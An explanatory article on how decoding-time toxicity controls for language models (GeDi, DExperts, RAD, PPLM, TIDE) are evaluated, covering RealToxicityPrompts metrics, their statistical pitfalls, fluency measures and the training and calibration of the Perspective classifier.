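# Evaluating decoding-time toxicity controls: metrics, classifier judges and evaluator overlap

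## What is a decoding-time toxicity control, and how is one tested?

A decoding-time toxicity control makes a language model write less toxic text by altering generation while the model runs, without retraining it. Most researchers in this field use the definition of toxicity that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, gives for its classifier Perspective. It covers comments that are disrespectful, rude or unreasonable and will probably drive other participants away from the conversation. Developers train language models on huge quantities of web text, some of it abusive, and the models reproduce the abuse even after harmless openings. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, gave five models sentence openings that Perspective rated non-toxic and let each model continue every opening 25 times. For roughly half of the openings, at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

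The same paper distinguished data-based methods from decoding-based ones, and that distinction still defines the subject. Data-based methods train the model further on cleaner text, while decoding-based methods change only how it generates text and leave its weights (the numbers it learned in training) alone. Decoding-based methods appeal to people who cannot afford to retrain a large model or have no access to its weights.

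### How a language model picks its next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and a difference of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely.

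Decoding is the rule that picks a token from this distribution. The program appends the chosen token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt yields the same continuation every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Unrestricted sampling occasionally picks one of the thousands of very improbable tokens and the text becomes incoherent, so most systems truncate the distribution first. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to some share p, often 0.9. The temperature is a number that divides all logits before the softmax. Lowering it below 1 concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, while raising it above 1 spreads probability more evenly.

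### Controls that reweight tokens

The crudest control is a blocklist. Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every listed profanity and slur to zero in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. On non-toxic prompts, the average toxicity score of each prompt's worst continuation fell only from 0.51 to 0.48, partly because much harmful text contains no listed word. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the dangerous next token is "her".

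A better control needs a steering signal, which is a score or auxiliary model that indicates which tokens to favour in context. In *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), the signal comes from a small language model that can write in a toxic or non-toxic mode. At each step, the control runs the small model in both modes and compares the probabilities they give each candidate token. Bayes' rule converts this comparison into a probability that the text, with that token added, is non-toxic. The control then multiplies the large model's own probability for the token by this figure, raised to a power greater than 1 for stronger steering. This is faster than using an ordinary classifier, because two passes of the small model cover the whole vocabulary, while a classifier would have to process every candidate separately.

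DExperts, from Liu and colleagues, works directly on the logits. They fine-tuned one small model, the expert, on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked toxic, and another, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had. Both sets come from the Jigsaw data, comments with human toxicity labels that Jigsaw released for public competitions. The new distribution is

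softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the expert and the anti-expert and α sets the strength (2.0 in their main test). If the anti-expert's logit for "her" exceeds the expert's by 1.5, the token loses 3 from its logit and its weight falls about twentyfold. The subtraction also explains what the expert is for. Both small models write like internet commenters, and that shared style cancels out, leaving mostly the contrast in toxicity. The method can do without a separate expert: when Liu and colleagues put the base model in its place, toxicity still came out slightly below GeDi's, but the text was less fluent and less varied than with the full pair. Because only output probabilities enter the formula, Liu and colleagues could steer a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's online interface, which exposed just the top 100 tokens at each step.

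GeDi and DExperts both compare a toxic and a non-toxic prediction of the next token. *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a single "critic" to predict, from an unfinished text, what score the finished text will get. The method multiplies a token's probability by the predicted score after the token is added, divided by the predicted score before.

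### One step of RAD by hand

Reward-Augmented Decoding, or RAD, is the simplest of these methods to write down, and current papers still use it as a baseline. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on two million comments from the Jigsaw data so that it outputs a single number between 0 and 1 for any text, including an unfinished one. In this use a higher number, the reward, means less toxic. At each step RAD takes the k most probable tokens, appends each in turn to the text so far, scores the k results, and samples from

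softmax(z + βρ)

where z holds the k logits, ρ the k rewards, and β the strength of steering. In their detoxification runs on GPT-2 Large, k was 20 or 50 and β ran from 10 to 300.

Take the prompt "The referee was a complete" and suppose that k is 3. The logits and rewards below are invented for the illustration.

| Candidate | Logit z | Reward ρ | Probability, no control | z + 10ρ | Probability, β = 10 | z + 100ρ | Probability, β = 100 |
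|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 3.0 | 0.55 | 69% | 8.5 | 9% | 58.0 | below 0.1% |
| mystery | 2.0 | 0.85 | 25% | 10.5 | 67% | 87.0 | 3% |
| gentleman | 0.5 | 0.90 | 6% | 9.5 | 24% | 90.5 | 97% |

At β = 10, the reward gap of 0.30 between "idiot" and "mystery" is worth 3 logit points, enough to overturn the 1-point lead of "idiot". The language model's original logits still affect the ranking, so "mystery" stays ahead of "gentleman". At β = 100, they have little effect. A reward gap of only 0.05 is now worth 5 points, and "gentleman", originally the least likely word, gets nearly all the probability.

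That matters because the reward model is not accurate to 0.05. Deng and Raffel report a mean squared error of 0.0147 on held-out comments, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.12, so strong steering can act on differences that are mostly noise. In their results with k at 20, raising β from 10 to 300 cut the average worst-case toxicity from 0.265 to 0.099, compared with 0.384 for GPT-2 Large without control. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a reference model, from 12.5 to 20.0, with most of the increase coming after β = 100.

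RAD adds proportionally less computation when the model it controls is larger. Deng and Raffel estimate that it multiplies computation by 3.4 on GPT-2 Large but by only 1.03 on LLaMA 65B, which is much larger than the reward model.

### Controls that act elsewhere

PPLM, the oldest of the standard baselines, changes the model's hidden states rather than changing its output probabilities directly. Hidden states are the intermediate numbers from which the model computes its logits. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) attached a small classifier to those of GPT-2. At each token, PPLM calculates which direction to move the stored hidden states to improve the classifier's score, then takes three to ten small steps in that direction before the model picks the token. This is slow; Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2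 for plain GPT-2.

Later methods intervene on hidden states with less computation. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences through a model and measured how well each neuron's activation separates the two groups. Its method, AURA, scales down each neuron's output according to how well it separates them, leaving neurons that do no better than chance unchanged and reducing the output of a perfect detector to zero. AURA is a borderline case under the definition at the top of this section because a developer can build the scaling permanently into the weights and then run the model as usual. Other activation-steering methods estimate a direction that separates toxic from non-toxic hidden states and push the model's states away from the toxic side. The most recent variation, TIDE, from *Test-Time Detoxification without Training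 or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), intervenes on the input instead, adjusting the numerical representation of the prompt until the continuation scores as acceptable.

Another method leaves generation unchanged, draws several finished samples and keeps the one that the steering signal scores best. How well this works depends on how often the model writes something suitable unaided. Dathathri and colleagues tested it on sentiment and topic control. For positive or negative sentiment, selection raised the success rate, as judged by human annotators, from 19.3% to 41.5%, slightly more than nudging the hidden states did (39.6%), and combining the two reached 73.7%. For topics, selection raised the rate only from 11.1% to 15.8%, because GPT-2 seldom wrote about the target topic unaided. Detoxification on ordinary prompts should be about as easy as sentiment control, or easier,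 because most samples are already harmless.

### The standard test

Nearly every paper since 2021 follows the procedure of Liu and colleagues, who adapted it from Gehman and colleagues.

The test begins with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings. To build it, Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from a web corpus with Perspective, took 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale and cut each sentence in half. Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 openings at random from the non-toxic ones because they were concerned about users who get abuse without asking for it. Deng and Raffel also used the non-toxic 10K subset. Saglam and Kalogerias chose the 1,199 openings of the "challenging" subset because the unsteered models already score low for toxicity on the rest.

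The experimenters then sample continuations of each prompt with and without the control, usually 25 per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. They nearly always use a plain pretrained model without the safety training that a commercial chatbot receives, so the results concern raw text completion.

A classifier, a language model or a person judges every continuation and gives it a score. Most papers in this literature use Perspective, which Jigsaw will switch off on 31 December 2026. Researchers then calculate the highest score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-2 Large, Liu and colleagues reported that the average highest score was 0.527 without control and 0.314 with the largest version of DExperts, while the share of prompts fell from 0.520 to 0.128.

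A control could reach perfect toxicity scores by making the model write gibberish, so the last step checks text quality. Dathathri and colleagues warned that steering "left unchecked" leads to what they call fooling examples, improbable text that satisfies the classifier. Evaluators usually measure perplexity under a larger model and count distinct word sequences to catch repetition. In Liu and colleagues' test, for example, GeDi lowered average maximum toxicity to 0.363 but raised perplexity from 25 to 60, while DExperts raised it to 32.

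These figures are hard to compare across papers, even when the procedure looks the same. In Gehman and colleagues' comparison, PPLM had the lowest toxicity of any method, with an average maximum of 0.32 against 0.51 for GPT-2 alone. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it barely lowered toxicity (0.520 against 0.527). Liu and colleagues steered a larger GPT-2 with a retrained classifier, which may explain part of the difference. Sample size also differed. To save time, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM and 25 for every other method, and the highest of 10 scores tends to be lower than the highest of 25.

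The perplexity column has a similar problem. Deng and Raffel list GPT-2 at 11.31, while Liu and colleagues reported 25.45 in 2021, yet the two papers' values for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts match to the second decimal. Deng and Raffel recomputed the toxicity scores, but they say they took baseline results from earlier papers unless stated otherwise. RAD's large lead in fluency over DExperts (a perplexity of about 13 against 32) is probably due partly to this mixture of old and new values.

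Researchers still use GeDi, DExperts and RAD as standard baselines in 2026, partly out of habit. Saglam and Kalogerias ran all three on GPT-2 Large, but on newer models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 they used only RAD and one other decoding-based method, because the rest were too closely tied to GPT-2.

### Two scores, one claim

Every such test involves two measures of toxicity. The control uses a steering signal to shape the text, and a judge scores the output. The control is built to lower toxicity as measured by the steering signal, but the published claim is based on the judge's scores, so the strength of the evidence depends on how independent the two measures are.

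Gehman and colleagues identify over-reliance on swearwords as a known fault of toxicity detectors. Suppose the classifier that steers the model and the one that judges its output both have this fault, and both miss politely phrased insults. Steering will then reduce swearing but leave the polite insults in place, or even favour them. The judge will record a success because it misses the same insults. A judge with different faults would catch at least some of them.

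The methods above differ in how much the model that steers the output overlaps with the judge that scores it. Krause and colleagues trained GeDi's guide on Jigsaw comments but had people rate the output for toxicity. For their sentiment experiments, Dathathri and colleagues steered with a classifier trained on one set of film reviews and evaluated the output with human ratings and a classifier trained on another set. TIDE has the most overlap, since its main experiments use Perspective both to steer and to grade. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that their method, unlike its rivals, has access to the judge during optimisation. RAD falls in between. Its reward model is a separate network from the judge, but it learned what counts as toxic from comments released by Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective.

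## What do the standard metrics compute?

Once the judge has scored every continuation, the evaluator has a table with one row per prompt and one column per continuation. With 10,000 prompts and 25 continuations of each, the table holds 250,000 scores. Papers on detoxification summarize the table in two or three numbers, and the choice of summary affects how large an improvement looks.

### Three summaries of one table

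Write sᵢⱼ for the judge's score of continuation j of prompt i, N for the number of prompts and k for the number of continuations per prompt. (This k has nothing to do with the k in RAD, which counts candidate tokens.) Then

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Toxicity probability = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5]

Mean toxicity = (1/(N·k)) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The first two metrics come from Gehman and colleagues, who set k to 25. Later papers often call them "average max toxicity" and "toxic rate". "Toxic rate" is a misleading name because it suggests a share of texts, when the metric counts prompts. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual version of the test, adds mean toxicity and uses 10 continuations.

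The three summaries can disagree about the same prompt. The scores below are invented, with k at 4.

| Prompt | Scores | Highest | At least one score of 0.5 or more | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.62 | 0.62 | yes | 0.21 |
| B | 0.40, 0.45, 0.47, 0.48 | 0.48 | no | 0.45 |
| C | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.06 | no | 0.04 |
| All prompts | | 0.39 | 33% | 0.23 |

Prompt A counts as a failure because one of its four continuations is over the toxicity threshold, while Prompt B counts as clean even though all four of its continuations are borderline and its mean score is twice as high. Gehman and colleagues read toxicity probability as a measure of how frequently a model generates toxicity, which is only loosely true. In this example, toxicity probability is 33%, but only one of the twelve continuations (8%) is over the threshold.

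### The effect of k

If every continuation has the same chance p of being toxic, the chance that at least one of k continuations is toxic is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The columns below use values of k from published tests.

| Toxic continuations (p) | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 92.8% |
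| 20% | 48.8% | 67.2% | 89.3% | 99.6% |

With 25 continuations per prompt, toxicity probability responds strongly to changes in the toxicity rate when toxicity is rare, but only weakly when it is common. A control that cuts the rate from 1% to 0.2% lowers toxicity probability from 22.2% to 4.9%. Cutting the rate from 20% to 10% removes far more toxic text but lowers toxicity probability only from 99.6% to 92.8%. Partial improvements on hard prompts may therefore barely change the metric. In a test by Saglam and Kalogerias with 25 continuations of each challenging prompt, GPT-2 Large without control had a toxicity probability of 99.1%.

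Real prompts differ in how often they produce toxic text, and toxicity probability depends on how the toxicity is distributed among them. If 1% of all continuations are toxic and the risk is the same for every prompt, toxicity probability at k = 25 is 22.2%. If the same 1% comes entirely from one in fifty prompts, and those prompts produce toxic text half the time, toxicity probability is 2%. The metric is therefore closer to a measure of how widely toxicity is spread across prompts than of how much there is.

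The formula also helps interpret the best-known finding from RealToxicityPrompts, that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of non-toxic prompts. If all those prompts were equally risky, a rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce that figure. The true average rate must be at least that high, because uneven risk lowers the metric for a given average rate. Still, a model can produce toxic text for about half of non-toxic prompts even when nearly all its individual continuations are harmless. *GLaM* (2021), the paper on a language model of that name, similarly found that even for prompts with low toxicity, a batch of 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens was very likely to include one the judge rated toxic.

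Expected maximum toxicity also depends on k, though no simple formula describes how. Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 write 10,000 texts without a prompt and repeatedly drew random samples from them. The highest toxicity score averaged 0.44 in samples of 25 and 0.65 in samples of 100. A model's expected maximum toxicity is therefore defined only for a stated k. Stanford's HELM Classic leaderboard, for instance, uses 5 continuations per prompt, so its results are not directly comparable with the 25-sample metrics of Gehman and colleagues.

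Anyone who has kept the individual scores can repair such a mismatch. If t of a prompt's n continuations are toxic, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them is

1 − C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A prompt with one toxic continuation among 25 counts as a full failure at k = 25 and as 0.4 of a failure at k = 10. The expected maximum works the same way: sort the n scores from lowest to highest and weight the j-th by C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k). With these formulas, Gehman and colleagues could have put their other methods on the same 10-continuation footing as PPLM at no extra cost.

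### What the 0.5 threshold discards

Toxicity probability depends only on whether a score reaches 0.5. A control that turns violent abuse (0.95) into ordinary rudeness (0.55) therefore doesn't improve the metric, while one that lowers a text's score from 0.51 to 0.49 improves it as much as one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.01.

Saglam and Kalogerias's main results for GPT-2 Large show how much the choice of metric can matter. On the 1,199 challenging prompts, with three continuations each, TIDE and RAD at β = 75 had the same mean toxicity, 0.122, and almost the same expected maximum toxicity, 0.156 and 0.159. But TIDE's toxicity probability was 0.3%, or roughly 4 prompts, while RAD's was 6.6%, or roughly 79. Since RAD had the same mean despite many more failures, it must have scored lower than TIDE on many prompts.

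TIDE stops adjusting the prompt as soon as the continuation scores below 0.5, a stopping point Saglam and Kalogerias chose to save computation. Its toxicity probability is therefore calculated at the same threshold the method uses to stop, and some of its continuations may score just below it. Avoiding 75 failures still matters if 0.5 is a sensible threshold, which depends on what the judge's raw score means. Reporting the share of prompts above several thresholds, such as 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, would be a simple check. If the advantage exists only at 0.5, it is probably an artefact of the stopping rule.

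Averages of raw scores have the opposite weakness, because they count changes among texts that are all harmless. When Deng and Raffel raised RAD's β from 100 to 300, expected maximum toxicity fell by a third, from 0.148 to 0.099. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell only from 0.5% to 0.1%, so nearly all of the one-third drop came from lowering scores that were already far below any plausible threshold.

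### Why a maximum amplifies the judge's mistakes

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts gives a model that produces no toxic text a toxicity probability of 22.2% at k = 25. A prompt counts as toxic if the judge flags any of its 25 continuations, whether or not the flag is correct. Missed toxicity affects the score less on prompts with several toxic continuations, because the judge only has to catch one.

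False alarms can even reverse the ranking of two controls. Suppose that 0.5% of continuations are toxic, and that the judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Without control, toxicity probability is 29.6%. A control that removes all toxicity and changes nothing else lowers it to 22.2%. A control that leaves every toxic text in place but avoids the harmless wording that sets off the judge gets a much better score, 9.5%. This happens because false alarms outnumber real detections. The share of flagged texts would be distorted too (1.4%, 1.0% and 0.4%), but taking the maximum widens the gap between the two controls from 0.6 to about 13 percentage points. The second control is fairly plausible. Gehman and colleagues note that detectors tend to overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity, so a control that made the model avoid such mentions could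 gain in this way.

Small random errors also raise the highest score as the number of samples, k, grows. If a judge's scores for equally harmless texts scatter around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of 3 scores averages about 0.14 and the highest of 25 about 0.20. The mean stays at 0.10 for any k, which is a good reason to report mean toxicity alongside the other two metrics, even though it gives little information about worst cases.

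### Confidence intervals

Gehman and colleagues report a standard deviation with each expected maximum, such as 0.51 with a deviation of 0.22 for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. This deviation measures how much the maximum varies across prompts. The uncertainty of the average is far smaller, and readers can easily confuse the two.

To estimate that uncertainty, an evaluator should resample prompts. The 25 continuations of a prompt resemble each other, so 250,000 scores from 10,000 prompts carry much less information than 250,000 unrelated scores would. The procedure, a form of the bootstrap, is short:

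1. Reduce each prompt to one number, such as its highest score, or 1 or 0 for toxic or not.
2. Draw N prompts at random from the N in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average their numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

For a plain average, this is very close to 1.96 standard deviations divided by √N on either side. With Gehman and colleagues' standard deviation of 0.22, the margin is about ±0.004 for 10,000 prompts, ±0.012 for the 1,199 challenging prompts and ±0.043 for a 100-prompt pilot.

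When two controls run on the same prompts, the evaluator should subtract their results prompt by prompt and resample the differences. A prompt that is hard for one control is usually hard for the other, and the subtraction removes this shared variation, so the interval for the difference is often much narrower than the two separate intervals would suggest. Saglam and Kalogerias used a related paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to check whether TIDE's scores were lower than its rivals' across prompts. This test does not estimate the size of the difference, as an interval would. The results tables in Saglam and Kalogerias and in Deng and Raffel contain only point values.

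The bootstrap can't give a useful interval when there are no observed failures. TIDE had none on any of the 1,199 prompts in the 25-continuation test, so every resample also gives a failure rate of zero. The usual substitute is the "rule of three", by which zero failures in N trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/N, or 0.25% here. None of these intervals accounts for error from a biased judge or an unrepresentative set of prompts, and with 10,000 prompts those are likely to be the larger problems.

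### Perplexity and its reference model

Perplexity, the usual check on fluency, comes from a reference model that reads the continuation and assigns a probability to each of its T tokens given everything before it:

Perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ ln P(xₜ | prompt, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the reference model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1 in 20. Deng and Raffel used GPT-2 XL as the reference model for text generated by GPT-2 Large.

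Gehman and colleagues also published perplexities, but they ran the modified GPT-2 over human-written web text and measured how well it predicted that text. Plain GPT-2 scored 18.04, and a control that boosts non-toxic vocabulary scored 19.00. This shows that the control leaves the model's predictions for ordinary prose mostly intact. It is weaker evidence about the text the model writes with the control applied, and the comparison leaves out PPLM.

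Lower perplexity does not always mean better text. A model stuck in a loop gets very low perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict. Restricting the choice of tokens also lowers perplexity without any steering. When Deng and Raffel let RAD choose from 50 candidate tokens instead of 20, at β = 10, perplexity rose from 12.54 to 16.86 while toxicity hardly changed (0.265 and 0.267). Increasing β from 10 to 200 raised perplexity by less.

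Saglam and Kalogerias compared two choices of reference model. They scored continuations from four uncontrolled models twice, first using a larger model from the same family as each, then using Qwen3-14B for all four.

| Model that wrote the text | Perplexity, same-family reference | Perplexity, Qwen3-14B reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.36 | 5.31 | +58% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.54 | 4.46 | +26% |
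| GPT-2 Large | 4.13 | 5.07 | +23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.28 | 4.09 | −4% |

Llama looks more fluent than Qwen when each model is scored with a reference model from its own family, but less fluent when both are scored with the Qwen reference. The same switch moves Gemma from first place to last. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to differences in training data and in how each family splits text into tokens, which lead one family's models to assign low probability to another's natural phrasing. They conclude that same-family references are fairer and that Llama "is indeed more fluent" than Qwen.

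The first half of that conclusion is more convincing than the second. A common reference from one competitor's family is plainly a poor basis for comparison. But the same-family column uses a different reference in every row, so its values are not on a common scale either. The reference for Llama has 70 billion parameters and the one for Qwen has 8 billion, and a stronger reference tends to give lower perplexities to any fluent text. Neither column establishes which model writes better. Perplexity can support a comparison of controls on the same base model, with one reference and one sampling rule.

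### Distinct n-grams and MAUVE

Evaluators use distinct n-grams to catch the repetition that perplexity misses. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the score is the number of different n-grams divided by the length of the text. "The cat sat on the cat sat on" has eight words and four different two-word sequences, so it scores 0.5. Nonsense can easily score high. When Deng and Raffel compared methods for making text more positive, PPLM had the highest distinct two-token score, 0.86, even though its perplexity was 142, compared with 11 for plain GPT-2.

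MAUVE compares two collections of text. It converts each text into a vector, groups similar vectors into clusters, and calculates the share of each collection in each cluster. It then summarises how far the two sets of shares diverge as a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means they match. Researchers designed MAUVE to compare machine text with human text. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) instead compares steered text with the same model's unsteered text, using 1,000 prompts. This version measures how much the control has changed the model's writing overall, which suits non-toxic prompts, where most continuations need no change. A high score cannot be the only goal, because a control that does nothing would score best, and a control that works has to change at least the toxic texts.

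### Comparing toxicity at equal fluency

Stronger steering nearly always lowers toxicity but makes the text worse. Deng and Raffel's full results for RAD on GPT-2 Large, with 20 candidate tokens, show how this trade-off changes.

| β | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct two-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.54 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.232 | 4.2% | 12.57 | 0.81 |
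| 30 | 0.211 | 2.6% | 12.69 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.06 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.70 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 0.2% | 15.93 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 19.97 | 0.76 |

Raising β from 10 to 100 lowers expected maximum toxicity by 0.117 and raises perplexity by 1.2 points. Raising β from 100 to 300 lowers expected maximum toxicity by another 0.049 and raises perplexity by another 6.3 points, which is about thirteen times as much perplexity per unit of toxicity reduction. Diversity also starts to fall.

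A paper that reports RAD at one setting can therefore make it look either very safe or very fluent, and another method can beat it on toxicity by steering harder. The fair comparison is to run each method at several strengths, plot toxicity against perplexity, and compare toxicity at the same perplexity. On the challenging prompts with GPT-2 Large, TIDE's expected maximum toxicity of 0.156 is almost the same as RAD's at β = 75. At nearly equal perplexity (5.53 for TIDE, 5.50 for RAD at β = 50), TIDE's is lower by 0.053. On Llama 3.1-8B, the difference at matching perplexity shrinks to 0.010 (0.184 for TIDE, 0.194 for RAD), which is small enough to need a confidence interval.

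Troshin and colleagues based their whole evaluation on such curves. They tested a more efficient version of RAD whose reward model scores all candidate tokens in a single pass. When trained on the original reward model's scores, this version had a curve close to the original's. When trained directly on the Jigsaw labels, it had slightly worse perplexity at the low-toxicity end, a difference that testing only one moderate setting could have hidden. They also reran DExperts on 1,000 prompts at several strengths, with the same limit of 20 candidate tokens. The more efficient RAD still had the better curve, so RAD's advantage over DExperts is probably not just due to tighter sampling or old perplexity values.

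## What are the judges, and what were they trained on?

Every metric in the previous section starts from a judge's score, and in most published results the judge is Perspective. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help newspapers and forums moderate comments, and researchers then adopted it for other purposes. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

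### How Perspective arrives at a score

The public definition of toxicity in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion. According to Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), the people who labelled the training comments had looser instructions, which also covered any comment "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that either condition was therefore enough, so a comment could be labelled toxic for rudeness alone.

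They also doubt the link between toxicity and leaving a discussion. In one experiment they cite, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced their time on the sites. Neither version of the definition fits a language model's continuation very well, because a 20-token fragment isn't part of a discussion that anyone could leave.

Rieder and Skop reconstructed the labelling from interviews, documentation and public code. Workers on the Crowdflower platform rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. They also answered five yes-or-no questions about profanity, sexual content, identity-based attacks, insults and threats. At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw merged their answers into one label.

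ModsysML, a software project that reproduces Jigsaw's guidance for users, gives a different number, 3 to 10 raters per comment. In this account, the label is the share of raters who called the comment toxic, so six out of ten gives a label of 0.6. The two descriptions may refer to different periods. The number of raters matters because three can produce only four labels (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1), which is a coarse basis for a score that papers report to three decimal places.

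The comments came from Wikipedia's discussion pages, The New York Times and other forums. For languages with little labelled text, Jigsaw machine-translated labelled English comments.

The model that learned from these labels has changed several times. Rieder and Skop describe early work that counted words regardless of order, followed by neural networks that read each word as a vector of numbers. The most detailed description of a later model is by Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. It works as follows:

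1. The model reads a text as raw bytes, so it needs no fixed vocabulary and copes better with misspellings and emojis.
2. At each position it scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends them, giving more weight to blocks with higher scores. This replaces the usual division into tokens.
3. It halves the length of the resulting sequence and passes it through a transformer, the standard architecture of modern language models, with 28 layers in the version Jigsaw deployed.
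4. A final layer outputs a number between 0 and 1.

Jigsaw pretrained this model on an equal mix of multilingual web text and about 4.6 billion comments and messages, hiding short stretches of text for the model to restore. It then trained the model on 38 million records with human toxicity labels, mostly English and drawn from text that Perspective's clients had submitted.

It would be a mistake to assume that this model scored the English continuations in detoxification papers. Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten new languages and left the languages it already served, including English, on their existing models. Lees and colleagues planned to move the others over later. For English there was little to gain. On their test comments the existing service had an AUC of 0.974 and the new model 0.977. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen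 non-toxic one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

*Lost in Distillation* (Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, 2022) describes a more plausible candidate for the English service in those years. Jigsaw's researchers trained a large "teacher" model, built on the BERT architecture, on the public Civil Comments data, 3 million privately held comments with human labels, and 2 million examples meant to reduce bias. They then had the teacher score another 28 million comments and used those scores to train a much smaller, faster convolutional network to imitate it.

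By 2021, six Perspective attributes had reached production status, each with its own score: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack and threat. Detoxification papers nearly always use only the toxicity score, but some other studies use different ones. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) search for prompts that draw toxic replies from chatbots. They leave out the toxicity score and take the average or maximum of six others. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit absent from its published documentation. A 20-token continuation fits within that limit, but most chatbot answers are longer.

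### What does a score of 0.7 mean?

Researchers disagree about whether Jigsaw's toxicity score can be read as a probability. Corbo and colleagues, citing Gehman and colleagues, argue that the score is meaningful as a confidence level because Jigsaw calibrated it with isotonic regression. Hartmann and colleagues reply that it doesn't correspond to any real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalised it against an artificial dataset in which half the comments were toxic.

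Isotonic regression uses texts with known labels to convert a classifier's raw scores into calibrated ones. It finds the function that brings the scores closest to the labels without ever giving a higher raw score a lower calibrated one. For example, if four comments have raw scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and only the second and fourth are toxic, then the toxic comment at 0.4 and the harmless one at 0.6 are in the wrong order. The procedure pools these two, and the calibrated scores become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

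The output is indeed a probability, but only for texts like those used in the fitting. If half of these were toxic, a score of 0.7 means that 70% of comments with that score are toxic *in a collection that is half toxic*. The two claims are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is really about whether readers may carry the number over to other text. They may not, at least without a correction. If the share of toxic texts is π, and if toxic and harmless texts each resemble their counterparts in the calibration set, Bayes' rule turns a score s into

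P(toxic) = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

| Score | Half of texts toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

If 1% of a model's continuations are toxic, a continuation that scores 0.7 would be toxic in about one case in fifty.

Jigsaw's own wording suggests a more generous reading. Its documentation, as quoted by Rieder and Skop, describes the score as "how likely it is that a reader would perceive the comment" as toxic. ModsysML reproduces guidance in which 0.9 means that nine out of ten people find the comment toxic. An earlier page by Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research group behind Perspective, refers to similarity to comments that people have called toxic. A share of readers differs from a share of comments. Seven in ten readers might object to a joke, regardless of how many other comments are toxic. Training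 on rater shares should push scores towards the share of readers, while calibration on a half-toxic set pulls them towards the share of comments. The score doesn't measure severity under any of these readings.

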